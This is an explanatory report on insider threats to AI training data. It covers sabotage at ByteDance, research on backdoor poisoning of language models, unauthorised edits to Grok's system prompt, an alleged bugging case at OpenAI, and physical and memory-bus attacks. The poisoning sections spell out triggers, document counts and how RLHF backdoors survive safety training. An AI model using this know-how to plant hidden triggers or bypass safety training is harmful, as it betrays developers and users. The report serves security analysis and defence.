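Chinese media call the case "poisoning", a word Tian rejects. Even if his former colleagues' account is accurate, he is mostly right in the strict sense of the word, because nearly all the changes they describe damaged the training software, not the contents of the data.

LlamaGen may be an exception. According to Z Finance, the noise went into text features that the team had calculated in advance and stored for training. The model learned partly from those features, so altering them would count as a crude form of data poisoning. 虎嗅网 reports instead that the noise went into the weights of the text encoder, the ready-made model that produces the features, so the sabotage would be tampering with a component rather than data poisoning.

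None of the accounts describes a hidden behaviour that a trigger would activate. The colleagues mention a "backdoor" on shared storage, but they mean a way to send commands to other machines, not a backdoor in a model.

When someone sabotages a training run, it visibly fails. The team knows something is wrong, even if it blames the wrong cause, and can return to an earlier saved version once it finds the problem. Goku lost weeks of work to sabotage, but ByteDance says its products were unaffected. A poisoned run, by contrast, appears to succeed, and whoever discovers the problem later has to find the bad records among billions of good ones and perhaps retrain the model.

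Destroying the data is even more obvious. A Beijing court sentenced an engineer surnamed Wang to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer system. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) calls it the city's first criminal case over damage to an AI model. According to DoNews' *北京首例破坏AI模型案宣判*, he logged in to a disused cluster without permission and deleted 89 terabytes of training data by mistake, which stopped training. The DoNews item is a machine-written summary and doesn't explain how a mistake led to a prison term, so its details may be unreliable.

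Recorded cases of poisoning are harder to find. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, cites the ByteDance case as evidence that even junior insiders can threaten a model. But it also reports that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild", although the programme's detectors had searched public model collections. This offers some reassurance about public models but little about those that companies keep private, and the report considers detection in large language models an unsolved problem.

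### How many documents an insider would need

Researchers long assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data to poison a model. If so, larger models would be safer, because they are trained on more data and an attacker would have to plant more documents to reach that percentage.

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data.

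Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then random words and word fragments. The researchers wanted the model to learn to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared and to behave normally otherwise. They ran each set-up three times and also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller model sizes, for a total of 72 models.

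One hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 were enough for every size of model. The 13-billion-parameter model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this gave it no noticeable protection.

The proportions are tiny. The researchers gave each standard model about 20 tokens of text per parameter (a token is a word or part of a word), so the largest one learned from 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens:

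420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 percent

That is one token in about 620,000. In the smallest model, trained on 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035 percent of the data. If the attack had required that percentage at every model size, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 5,400 documents instead of 250.

For an outsider, the hard part is getting the poisoned documents into the dataset. The developer may never collect the web page they appear on, or may filter them out, and text that ends in gibberish is easy to filter. An insider who can write to the dataset after filtering avoids both problems. Even a colleague who read a random sample of 10,000 documents would be very unlikely to find any of the 250 poisoned ones among hundreds of millions.

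Gibberish output is a nuisance that would be more useful to a saboteur than to a spy. The researchers also got models to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, but they did this by fine-tuning finished models on much smaller datasets. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. Nobody knows whether 250 documents could teach a model to obey harmful requests in this way during the main training run, or whether the number needed stays constant for models far larger than 13 billion parameters.

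Further training after the main run may also remove some behaviours. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1 percent of the data and then gave the models the usual training in helpfulness and safety. Three of their four attacks survived. The one that failed was meant to make the model answer harmful requests, probably the kind of attack developers worry about most. The gibberish attack survived even when only 0.001 percent of the data was poisoned. These experiments suggest that an insider could spoil a model's answers with very little data, but they are weaker evidence that an insider could quietly disable its safety training.

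### What a bribed labeller could do

Data labellers work on a later stage, where the datasets are far smaller. Many developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use these ratings to train a reward model to predict what people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Rando and Tramèr tested an attack on this process in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023). They assumed the attacker was a labeller who both writes questions and judges the answers. The labeller asks for something harmful, adds a secret word to the question and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. If this works, the finished model refuses harmful requests as usual but complies with anyone who includes the secret word.

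Poisoning just 0.5 percent of the ratings cut the reward model's accuracy in recognising the harmful answer from 75 to 44 percent when the secret word was present. But for models of up to 13 billion parameters, the backdoor reached the language model itself only when at least 5 percent of the ratings were poisoned.

If 20 labellers share the work equally, each controls 5 percent of it. A malicious labeller would have to use the secret word and choose the harmful answer every time, which colleagues rating the same questions would soon notice. With 1,000 labellers, an attacker would need to recruit 50 to control the same share. A corrupt supervisor, or someone at the labelling company who can edit the completed ratings, is a more realistic danger.

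Later work found a lower threshold for direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains the language model on the ratings without a separate reward model. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (2024), Pathmanathan and colleagues found that poisoning 0.5 percent of the ratings could be enough with this method, compared with at least 4 percent for the older method, which uses a reward model. The lower figure depended on choosing the examples with the most influence on the model. An engineer with access to the whole dataset could make that selection, but an ordinary labeller, who sees only their own tasks, couldn't.

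Rando and Tramèr's 5 percent figure dates from 2023. Two years later, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than the percentage, but they did not test this on human ratings. If this also holds for ratings, collecting more of them would protect developers less than the percentages imply. All of these results come from laboratories, and there is no well-documented public case of a labeller planting a backdoor for money.

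### Changing Grok without changing the data

An insider may be able to sabotage a chatbot by editing its system prompt instead of its training data. The system prompt is a set of written instructions from the developer that the model receives along with each user's question, so an edit can change the chatbot's answers to everyone within minutes.

This happened at least twice in 2025 to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February, users found that it had instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line without asking anyone, believing it would help. The company removed it.

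On 14 May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The person had got around the company's review process for such changes. xAI did not name the person or explain how they had done it.

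Both changes were discovered quickly because they affected answers that millions of people could see. A prompt that altered answers only for certain users or on an obscure subject might have lasted much longer. Prompts are also much easier to repair than poisoned models, since the company only has to restore the earlier text.

After the May incident, xAI promised additional checks to prevent employees from changing Grok's prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub. Outsiders can now read them, but have to trust xAI that the running chatbot uses the same ones.

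## The recording device in an OpenAI conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recording device, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in one of the company's San Francisco conference rooms. Nine days later the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors have charged him with intercepting conversations, and he has pleaded not guilty. Most of the public detail comes from the prosecutors' filings and has not yet been tested at trial.

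### From the television to an arrest

The device was a small circuit board with a microphone, a camera sensor and a memory card slot. *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly planting $14 recording device*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that its maker sells it for $14. OpenAI called it "sophisticated", apparently because of its software. *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company*, in Tom's Guide, mentions encryption, audio monitoring and data transfer.

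OpenAI determined that someone had installed the device around 28 September, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), a press release summarising the criminal complaint. Only executives and their assistants could book the room. They held leadership meetings and government briefings there, and often discussed proprietary research and product plans. According to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026), Alfozan worked on the product team and had no authority to use the room or join the meetings.

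Nobody filmed him planting the device because the room had no camera at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man*. Cameras elsewhere in the office recorded him near the room eight times in September, reports Kikar, an Israeli news site, though an employee could have had other reasons to be there. After the discovery, OpenAI put a camera in the room, and on 5 October it filmed him entering and apparently looking behind the television. That day, security staff checked a bag he had left elsewhere in the office. It held a second, similar recorder along with his wallet and ID, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026).

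Prosecutors also rely on a chatbot account associated with his wife, which they say shares several identifiers with his own. Between 24 and 30 September, someone used it to ask how to build, hide and remotely control an audio recorder. According to The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder*, some of the questions, on 27 and 28 September, mentioned the MAC address of the device in the conference room, a number that identifies one piece of network hardware. If the addresses match, whoever typed those questions almost certainly had the device or its details. A match would be much better evidence than the corridor footage, although the defence could still dispute who was typing.

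OpenAI says it used its own models to understand the device and trace it to an employee. Adam Pilton, a security adviser quoted in Cybernews' *OpenAI claims its AI busted a spying employee*, thinks people did the main investigative work and suspects that stored chatbot conversations were more useful than any analysis of the hardware. The complaint doesn't name the chatbot, so it is unclear whether OpenAI itself stored them.

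OpenAI gradually cut off Alfozan's access while it worked with the FBI and fired him on the day of his arrest, according to *Saudi National Caught by FBI Hiding Bug in Toilet Paper*, a Daily Caller News Foundation article carried by The Western Journal. Removing all his access at once would have protected more files, but it might have warned him.

### How an internal AI tool helped with the planning

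To record an executive meeting, an intruder needs to know where and when executives meet. Between 17 August and 16 September, Alfozan allegedly asked a productivity tool about building addresses, meeting room sizes, calendars, where senior leaders worked and where outside partners met OpenAI staff. In one request, he asked for a list of that day's meetings in a particular room.

Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian article based on Financial Times reporting, says he also repeatedly asked Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. Ministry officials visited OpenAI on 9 September. He looked up the visit and afterwards asked for any internal context, such as Slack messages. UA.News' *US court keeps former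 OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, which relays a Fortune article, reports that investigators also say he opened a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs".

None of this required him to break into anything. An employee could probably have found much of the same information by checking calendars, room lists and chat channels one by one. An AI tool connected to all of them can combine the information in a single answer, and the person asking doesn't need to know where it is stored. Each question would also have seemed innocent on its own, because anyone organising a partner's visit needs to know which rooms are free and how many people they hold.

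But the tool kept a better record than a calendar would have, because it stored dated questions showing what somebody wanted to know, in his own words, and not just which calendars he had opened. A month of questions about executives, outside partners and one particular room forms a pattern that a security team could look for. No account of the case says that the pattern raised an alarm at the time, and OpenAI seems to have looked into the questions only after it found the device.

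### Why the file logs had nothing to show

The recorder was plugged into a USB port, picked up the meeting through its own microphone and had its own memory card. It didn't log in to anything and nobody opened a document, so access logs had nothing to record and data-loss prevention software had nothing to block. Prosecutors say Alfozan also set the device up so that the television's settings would not reveal it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026).

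The board has Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, so he could have collected recordings without touching it again. A company can notice the connection if the device joins the office network or if someone searches the room for unfamiliar radio signals, but it is much less likely to notice if the device connects directly to a nearby laptop or phone. Once the recordings were on a personal computer, he could have copied them as often as he liked without using OpenAI's systems. Linwei Ding's uploads, by contrast, crossed Google's network, and Google could count them afterwards.

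That left the room itself as the place to stop the recording, and searching it worked. The rule about who could use the room evidently didn't keep the device out, but the published accounts don't say whether a lock enforced the rule. Alfozan's entry on 5 October doesn't show whether one did, because OpenAI was watching the room by then and had a reason to let him in.

On 13 October OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. This is consistent with everything prosecutors have alleged since, because a microphone doesn't collect any of these. The statement didn't cover training data, research documents or conversations, and OpenAI made it about six weeks before prosecutors described in court what they had found on his computer.

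### The card with no files and the computer with 540

In a filing of 23 November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer. These included dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September, many about what "may be trade secrets" (The Straits Times, *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*, 2026). He had allegedly sorted the files by date, renamed them by subject and used AI to transcribe some. He also appeared to have uploaded at least some recordings to Dropbox. Investigators searching his phone found a photograph of a confidential term sheet for a "strategic partnership" between OpenAI and another company.

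Antena 3 reports that the recordings total more than 160 hours and that at least one is of a meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. At a hearing the next day, prosecutor Nick Parker said there were 540 recordings, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Only dozens of them captured OpenAI meetings. The reports don't describe the others, so a good deal of the 160 hours may be unrelated to the company.

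The complaint, however, says that OpenAI recovered no files from the device's memory card. The two findings could both be true. The card was encrypted and OpenAI's staff couldn't read it, so it may have held recordings. He could also have moved earlier recordings to his computer over the wireless link.

The dates suggest another explanation for most of the files. If the device was in place from 28 to 30 September, it could have recorded at most 72 of the 160 hours, and none of the meetings in early September. Antena 3 attributes all 160 hours to the device behind the television, which is possible only if someone had also placed it there, or in another room, before 28 September.

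Otherwise there was a second source, perhaps the recorder in the bag or an ordinary phone. UA.News reports that Alfozan's iPhone contained pictures of another recording device and of television panels in other OpenAI rooms. Prosecutors see this as possible preparation for planting more devices, but the pictures could equally show places where he had already used one. None of the reports matches individual recordings to a device or a room.

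OpenAI found this device in its room search after about two days, which is quick. But if the September recordings are what prosecutors say they are, someone had already been recording OpenAI's meetings for most of the month.

The Dropbox uploads are also ambiguous, because people use Dropbox for private backups as well as for sharing. Copies probably exist outside his computer, and investigators will want to know who could open them, but none of the reports says that anyone else received a file. IANS's *OpenAI engineer held in US over secret recorder* noted in October that the authorities had not established that any information reached a foreign government or that the Saudi government had directed the recording.

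### The Saudi contacts and the defence's answer

Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family exchanged WhatsApp messages with Alfozan throughout 2025 and 2026 and repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI initiative in the kingdom. "Saudi needs you more then the US!" the royal wrote in May 2026, and Alfozan answered "100", meaning he agreed. He also said he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. According to Antena 3, he was also in touch with officials at the communications ministry, including the minister, who attended a round table he hosted in San Francisco in September.

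He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. A note called "Riyadh tasks", last edited on 13 September, listed finding an apartment there and finding a job for his wife. She and their baby left the United States the day after his arrest, on tickets that a Saudi military official had paid for, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.

His lawyers say he has "no special or covert ties" to the Saudi government and that he gave investigators access to his phone. He was about to start parental leave and had booked the flight before his arrest. He became a permanent resident in 2020 and had an interview about US citizenship on 6 November. According to the Financial Times, his lawyers describe him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions.

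Much of the Saudi evidence has an innocent reading. Alfozan is listed as a partner in a Riyadh venture capital firm, had spoken openly on a podcast about going home one day, and may have been planning to take a good job there. A man in that position would have officials among his contacts and an apartment on his list. Tinkering is harder to accept as an explanation for transcripts sorted by date and subject, if prosecutors have described them accurately. Prosecutors have not committed to a motive. In October they wrote that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both.

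### One charge and a $1 million bond

A grand jury indicted the defendant on 27 October for intercepting oral communications, not for stealing trade secrets or economic espionage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The charge covers secret recording regardless of the conversation's value. US federal law generally allows people to record conversations in which they take part, which may be why prosecutors stress that he did not attend the meetings.

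Magistrate judge Alex Tse first refused bail on 19 October, calling the risk that Alfozan would not appear in court "significant". The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to cover the bail and not to issue him travel documents. In November Vince Chhabria, the judge who had overturned Ding's espionage convictions that summer, questioned whether Alfozan should stay in jail unless the government disclosed evidence of something more serious.

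Prosecutors then told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. The defence cited this statement in a new request for bail. Prosecutors replied that the request wrongly presumed that their investigation was complete, according to a CNBC report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

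On 24 November Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. Alfozan has to pay half, and three friends guarantee the rest. He must wear a GPS monitor, keep to a curfew and stay in Northern California. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said. Parker told the same hearing that investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. This does not necessarily contradict the prosecutors' earlier statement, because a theft conviction requires more than possession, as it did in Ding's case.

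Alfozan's current lawyer, David Rizk, expects most or all of the government's concerns to "prove illusory". The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, although the defence plans to ask for a delay, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. Reports up to 27 November mention no additional charge.

### The stranger at the playground

OpenAI was warning its staff about spies before it found the device. The Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Mint, describes one scenario from OpenAI's training. An employee takes a child to a San Francisco playground, where a stranger who also has a child keeps turning up and making small talk. The stranger gradually starts asking about the employee's work, and turns out to be a spy. This technique, called elicitation, works because the conversation would be normal between two parents.

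The article presents the playground as a training scenario and doesn't say whether it happened to anyone at OpenAI. It also reports no confirmed case of the other approaches company leaders have described, in which outsiders offer money, listen to conversations in cafes or try to seduce employees. OpenAI illustrates seduction with a story about an American diplomat in Russia. A spy service sends a blonde woman to his hotel room with champagne, then a red-haired woman, and finally a young man. The article doesn't name the diplomat or give a date, and the story, even if true, didn't happen at an AI company.

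Anthropic and Google have given their employees similar warnings. Outsiders can't tell from these warnings how often such approaches occur, though the three companies may have private reasons for worrying, including incidents they have never disclosed. Randy Watt, who runs a security assessment firm, told the Journal that catching one person means "there are half a dozen out there". He offered no count to support this, and his firm benefits when companies are worried.

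Bribery has led to a conviction at another technology company. In 2022 a jury found Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia, and he was sentenced to 42 months. He had opened private information about two Twitter users, including the email address and phone number of a prominent critic of the kingdom. Courthouse News' *Judge May Free Ex-Twitter Worker in Saudi Spying Case* reported in 2019 that, according to prosecutors, Saudi Arabia gave him $300,000 and a luxury watch in return. A colleague, Ali Alzabarah, allegedly looked up 6,000 users for the kingdom, but he left for Saudi Arabia and has not stood trial.

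The Twitter case involved user records rather than training data or models, but it is relevant to AI companies because it shows that an employee may be paid a large sum for very little information. Abouammo's information would have fitted on a slip of paper, and he could have passed it on in conversation.

Prosecutors describe the royal's messages to Alfozan as job offers, which AI researchers receive all the time, and have not alleged that anyone paid him for information. Such an offer can still give an employee a reason to collect material before leaving, even if the person making it never asks for any.

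### What a conversation can carry

At a normal speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, 160 hours of continuous speech contains about 1.4 million words. That is roughly a fifth of the text that Ding copied from Google, so a microphone is even less able to capture a large training set than his method was. A recorder would also miss model weights, which nobody reads aloud, and would struggle to capture even a short program, because people discuss what code does without reciting it.

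People say aloud much of what a competitor would want to know about a dataset. A researcher can reveal in one sentence which archive the company has licensed, what share of the training text is computer code, or how strict a filter is. A competitor can also learn about failed experiments, which are less likely to appear in published papers. If a team hears that a rival spent three months on a method and gave it up, it can avoid doing the same.

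It is unclear how much of this a recorder in an executive conference room would capture. Prosecutors say the recordings concerned OpenAI's partnerships and capabilities, among other subjects, and no public account mentions training data. Executives are more likely to discuss whether to sign a contract with a data supplier than how to remove duplicates from the supplier's data. A spy who wanted that kind of technical detail would do better to listen to engineers at lunch, or to ask one of them at a playground, where a stranger can follow up on a vague answer, which a hidden recorder cannot do.

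Transcription software has made that less of a drawback. Listening to 160 hours of meetings would take someone four working weeks, most of them spent on pauses, greetings and scheduling. With transcripts, they can search for a supplier's name and find every mention in seconds. Companies that let staff keep automatic transcripts of their meetings create the same searchable record, which a thief who gets into the archive can use without planting a microphone.

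A recording could help an outsider plan to poison a model, because engineers discuss in ordinary meetings which websites they collect data from and what their filters remove. They may also mention who can change the data after filtering, and which of those people are unhappy at work.

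## Physical access to laptops, drives and servers

Someone with physical access to the laptop, drive or server that holds a dataset can copy the data and can often change it too, whereas a hidden microphone captures only what people say about it.

### Unlocked screens, travelling laptops and discarded drives

The simplest opportunity is an unlocked workstation whose owner has walked away. Whoever sits down has all the owner's permissions, and the logs record their actions under the owner's name. At a data scientist's desk, a few minutes could be enough to copy a folder of training examples or edit a cleaning script. RAND's 2024 study of model weights places automatic screen locks in the lowest of its five security levels, so even a defence against amateurs should include them.

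An intruder who finds the screen locked can still install a keystroke recorder. Attackers posing as overnight janitors did this at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. A recorder on a machine-learning engineer's computer would capture the password to the training data.

Attackers can also get at laptops when their owners take them out of the building. RAND cites news reports that someone apparently copied the contents of US commerce secretary Carlos Gutierrez's laptop during a trip to China in late 2007. Copying is in one respect worse than theft, because the owner still has the laptop and nobody reports a loss.

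Attackers can also take drives that organisations have thrown out without wiping or shredding, which is easy and carries little risk. A company with a large storage system replaces many drives, and a specialist may still be able to read data from those that have failed.

Guards do not always keep thieves out of data centres. Attackers broke into a facility in Chicago, incapacitated the guard and took server equipment worth thousands of dollars. It was the fourth break-in there in two years. Such thieves probably want to sell the equipment, but they also get any data on the disks. RAND adds that a capable attacker can hire local criminals anonymously, at almost no risk to itself.

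Government bodies have made public more than 20,000 US data breaches, almost 12 percent of which had some physical element. The figure covers every industry, and the people who compiled it may have defined "physical" more broadly than RAND does. None of the thefts and break-ins above involved an AI developer.

### When disk encryption helps

Disk encryption scrambles everything on a drive with a secret key. It works best when the computer is switched off. Someone who then steals the laptop, removes the drive or finds it in a skip cannot read the data without the password. Encryption therefore protects lost and discarded drives almost completely.

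Disk encryption does not protect an unlocked workstation. While the computer is running, it keeps the key in memory and decrypts each file for whoever is logged in. An attacker who wants to poison a dataset would prefer to find the machine in that state, since changing a file requires the same access as reading it.

A thief who takes a laptop that is locked but still running, or asleep, faces a password prompt, but the disk encryption key is usually still in memory. In a cold boot attack, the thief chills the memory chips so that they keep their contents through a restart, then reads the key from them. RAND thinks that probably only large organisations that carry out physical attacks at scale develop the expertise for such attacks. An employee can remove most of the danger by shutting the laptop down before travelling.

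Getting the password is often easier than breaking the encryption. An attacker can copy the encrypted drive in a hotel room, film the owner typing the password with a hidden camera and decrypt the copy later. Officials can also demand the password. When Sidd Bikkannavar, who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, returned from Chile, US border officers detained him and pressured him into letting them search his NASA phone.

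The surest way to protect data from laptop theft is to keep it off laptops. RAND's second security level requires companies to store model weights only on servers. If a company did the same with its datasets, someone who stole a laptop would get at most a login, which the company could cancel once the owner reported the loss. The rule is harder to follow for data than for weights because researchers like to keep a few thousand examples on hand to look through.

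### The 297 drives at the University of Illinois

An attacker who can't get to a computer can leave a device for an employee to connect. In 2024, a USB drive that types commands as soon as someone plugs it in cost about $80, and a charging cable with a hidden chip for remote control cost about $180. The computer treats the drive as a keyboard, so there is no file for a virus scanner to inspect.

This route also works on machines not connected to the internet. The security company ESET counted 17 families of malware over 15 years that used USB devices to reach isolated networks, and it suspected that states were behind all of them. According to RAND, the malware Agent.btz got into US Defense Department computers in 2008 from a USB device found in a car park at a base in the Middle East.

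The best evidence that people will plug in a stray drive is more than ten years old. For *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find* (2016), Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues left 297 drives in 30 places around the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign in April 2015. The places included car parks, corridors, classrooms and pavements. Some drives had keys attached or a return address, some were labelled "confidential" or "final exam solutions", and the rest were plain. The files on them were web pages that fetched an image from the researchers' server, so the team could tell when somebody opened one. The researchers ran no code on anyone's computer.

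People opened files on 135 of the drives, or 45 percent. The first took less than six minutes, and the median time was 6.9 hours. By the end of the week, 290 drives were gone from where the researchers had left them.

The paper puts the success rate at between 45 and 98 percent. The researchers observed the 45 percent, and the upper figure allows for people who may have plugged in a drive without opening a file. The upper figure is too high, because people returned 54 drives and the researchers counted 36 of those as never connected. That leaves at most 254 of 297 drives, or 86 percent.

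Tempting labels made no measurable difference. People opened half of the drives labeled as confidential or as exam material and 45 percent of the unlabeled ones. They opened 29 percent of the drives with a return address, probably because they could contact the owner without looking inside, although the difference could also be chance (p = 0.10).

Of the 62 people who answered a survey, 68 percent said they had wanted to return the drive and 18 percent said they were curious. They may have somewhat overstated their wish to return it. In 33 recorded cases, the drive held both holiday photographs and a CV that would have identified the owner, and 13 people opened a photograph first.

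Sixty-eight percent took no precautions. Five people deliberately used a computer they were willing to lose, and one of them wrote, "I sacrificed a university computer." Using a work computer this way is sensible for the employee, but it is about the worst choice for the employer, since that is the computer the attacker wants.

Applying the 45 percent directly to an AI company would be a mistake, because most of the survey respondents were students. In another study, commissioned by the trade association CompTIA, people opened only 17 percent of 200 drives left in public places in four cities. However, Tischer and colleagues found that people who connected the drives knew about as much about computers as their peers, so technical staff may not be immune.

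The experiment tested whether people would plug in a drive they had found, not whether doing so would infect their computers. Windows had already stopped running programs automatically from USB drives, so older attacks that relied on that feature no longer worked, but drives that pose as keyboards still did. Since macOS Ventura, released in 2022, Apple has required users of its newer laptops to approve a new USB accessory before it can exchange data with the computer. That should stop a device that somebody connects while the owner is away and the screen is locked. It will do less to stop a drive attached to a stranger's lost keys, because a person trying to identify the owner will click "Allow". A company gets more reliable protection by configuring its computers to refuse any device it hasn't approved.

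### What fits on two drives, and what fits on a phone

Whether a thief needs physical access at all depends on how big the dataset is. Suppose a language model learns from 15 trillion tokens of text, roughly the amount Meta used for Llama 3, and each token takes up about 4 bytes:

15,000,000,000,000 × 4 bytes = 60 terabytes

This is a plausible size for a frontier model. RAND repeats a rumour that GPT-4's training data came to more than 10 terabytes. A million fine-tuning examples at 2 kilobytes each take up only 2 gigabytes. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor contained about 420,000 tokens, or 1.7 megabytes at 4 bytes per token.

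| Data | Size | Sending it at 1 gigabit a second | Sending it at 10 megabits a second | Fits on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training text | 60 terabytes | 5.6 days | About 555 days | Two 30-terabyte drives |
| Fine-tuning set | 2 gigabytes | 16 seconds | 27 minutes | A phone |
| 250 poisoned documents | 1.7 megabytes | Under a second | About a second | Almost anything |

A thief would need most of a week to send the main training text over the network at a gigabit a second, and a company that monitors outgoing traffic should notice the transfer. At 10 megabits a second it might pass for a video call, but it would take a year and a half. Compression shrinks ordinary text to perhaps a third of its size, but the transfer would still take about six months.

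Carrying 60 terabytes out on two portable drives avoids the network, but each drive takes more than eight hours to fill, even at a gigabyte a second, which is fast for a portable drive. Someone posing as a cleaner with ten minutes in the server room could not do it. Pulling two drives out of a rack would not work either, because large storage systems spread their files over many drives, and any two would probably hold only fragments. The person best placed to steal that much data is someone who can leave a copy running overnight without being questioned, such as a storage administrator, or someone who gets hold of a complete set of backups.

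The fine-tuning set is easier to steal than the main training text because it is only about 2 gigabytes. An employee can copy it to a phone in a few minutes, and limits on outgoing data that would stop the larger theft may not catch a transfer that small. It may also be worth more per gigabyte, because much of the main training text comes from public web pages, whereas a company may have paid experts to write the fine-tuning examples.

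Poisoned documents are even smaller, and the attacker has to copy them in rather than out. A device that can type commands on a machine with write access to the dataset could download them in about a second. An attacker with brief physical access would therefore find it much easier to poison a large dataset than to steal it.

### What confidential computing promises

Disk encryption protects stored data, but the data must be decrypted for training. The server then holds it in memory, where the server's administrator can normally read it. If the server is rented, that administrator works for another organization.

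Confidential computing is supposed to keep administrators and thieves from reading data in a server's memory. The processor encrypts whatever it writes to the memory modules and decrypts it when reading it back, using a key that stays inside the chip. An administrator who inspects the memory, or a thief who freezes it, should find only encrypted data. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment (TEE) or an enclave. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that a customer rents on a shared server.

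The customer's software checks the attestation, the chip's signed statement of what is running, before it sends any secrets. But the cloud provider still has physical access to the servers.

### Why repeated ciphertext gives secrets away

Data travels between the processor and memory along a set of wires called the memory bus. Three research projects disclosed in 2025 intercepted traffic on this bus by fitting an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. Everything that passes between that module and the processor goes through the attacker's device.

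An interposer that only listens sees ciphertext, which ought to be useless. The trouble is the way server processors encrypt memory. In simplified form:

ciphertext = encrypt(key, address, data)

If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice under the same key, the same ciphertext appears on the wires both times. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defending against physical attacks, identifies this as a major root cause of two of the three attacks.

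Suppose a program stores the answer to a yes-or-no question at one address, and an observer sees the ciphertexts A, A, B, A in that order. The observer can't decrypt them but knows that the answer changed and then changed back. If the observer also knows that the first answer was "no", they can read the whole sequence. The same method works with more possible values. The observer makes the program write known values and notes the ciphertext for each, which builds a dictionary matching ciphertexts to values.

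This wouldn't work well for reading a training set. Ordinary text is so varied that the same passage is seldom stored at the same address twice, and a dictionary of all possible passages would be too large to build. The researchers targeted cryptographic keys instead, because programs handle keys in small, predictable steps.

To sign a statement, for example, the processor picks a secret one-time number and looks it up in a short table, a few bits at a time. If it looks up four bits at a time, the table has 16 entries. An observer who has recorded the ciphertext of all 16 can see which entry the processor fetches, and so learns those four bits. A 256-bit number takes 64 look-ups. The observer can then calculate the signing key from the whole number and the finished signature with ordinary arithmetic. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports getting one of Intel's attestation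 keys from a single signing operation.

Chip makers know how to avoid repeated ciphertext. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers did this by mixing a value that changed with every write into the encryption. But it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel wanted to protect up to a terabyte on servers. *TEE Anchor* says the older design was discontinued partly because of its performance.

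### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham, is the cheapest of the three attacks. KU Leuven says the hardware costs less than 50 euros. Unlike the other two interposers, this one interferes with the traffic, making two addresses lead to the same place in memory. The attacker can then use one address to access data that the processor is protecting under the other.

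The same researchers had found an earlier way to do this, called BadRAM, and chip makers responded by adding a check for duplicate addresses when the computer starts. The new interposer passes the check because it behaves like an ordinary connector at start-up and redirects traffic only later. Intel acknowledges in its response to the research that the attack gives read and write access to SGX-protected memory. An attacker could therefore alter data while the processor is working on it, as well as copy it.

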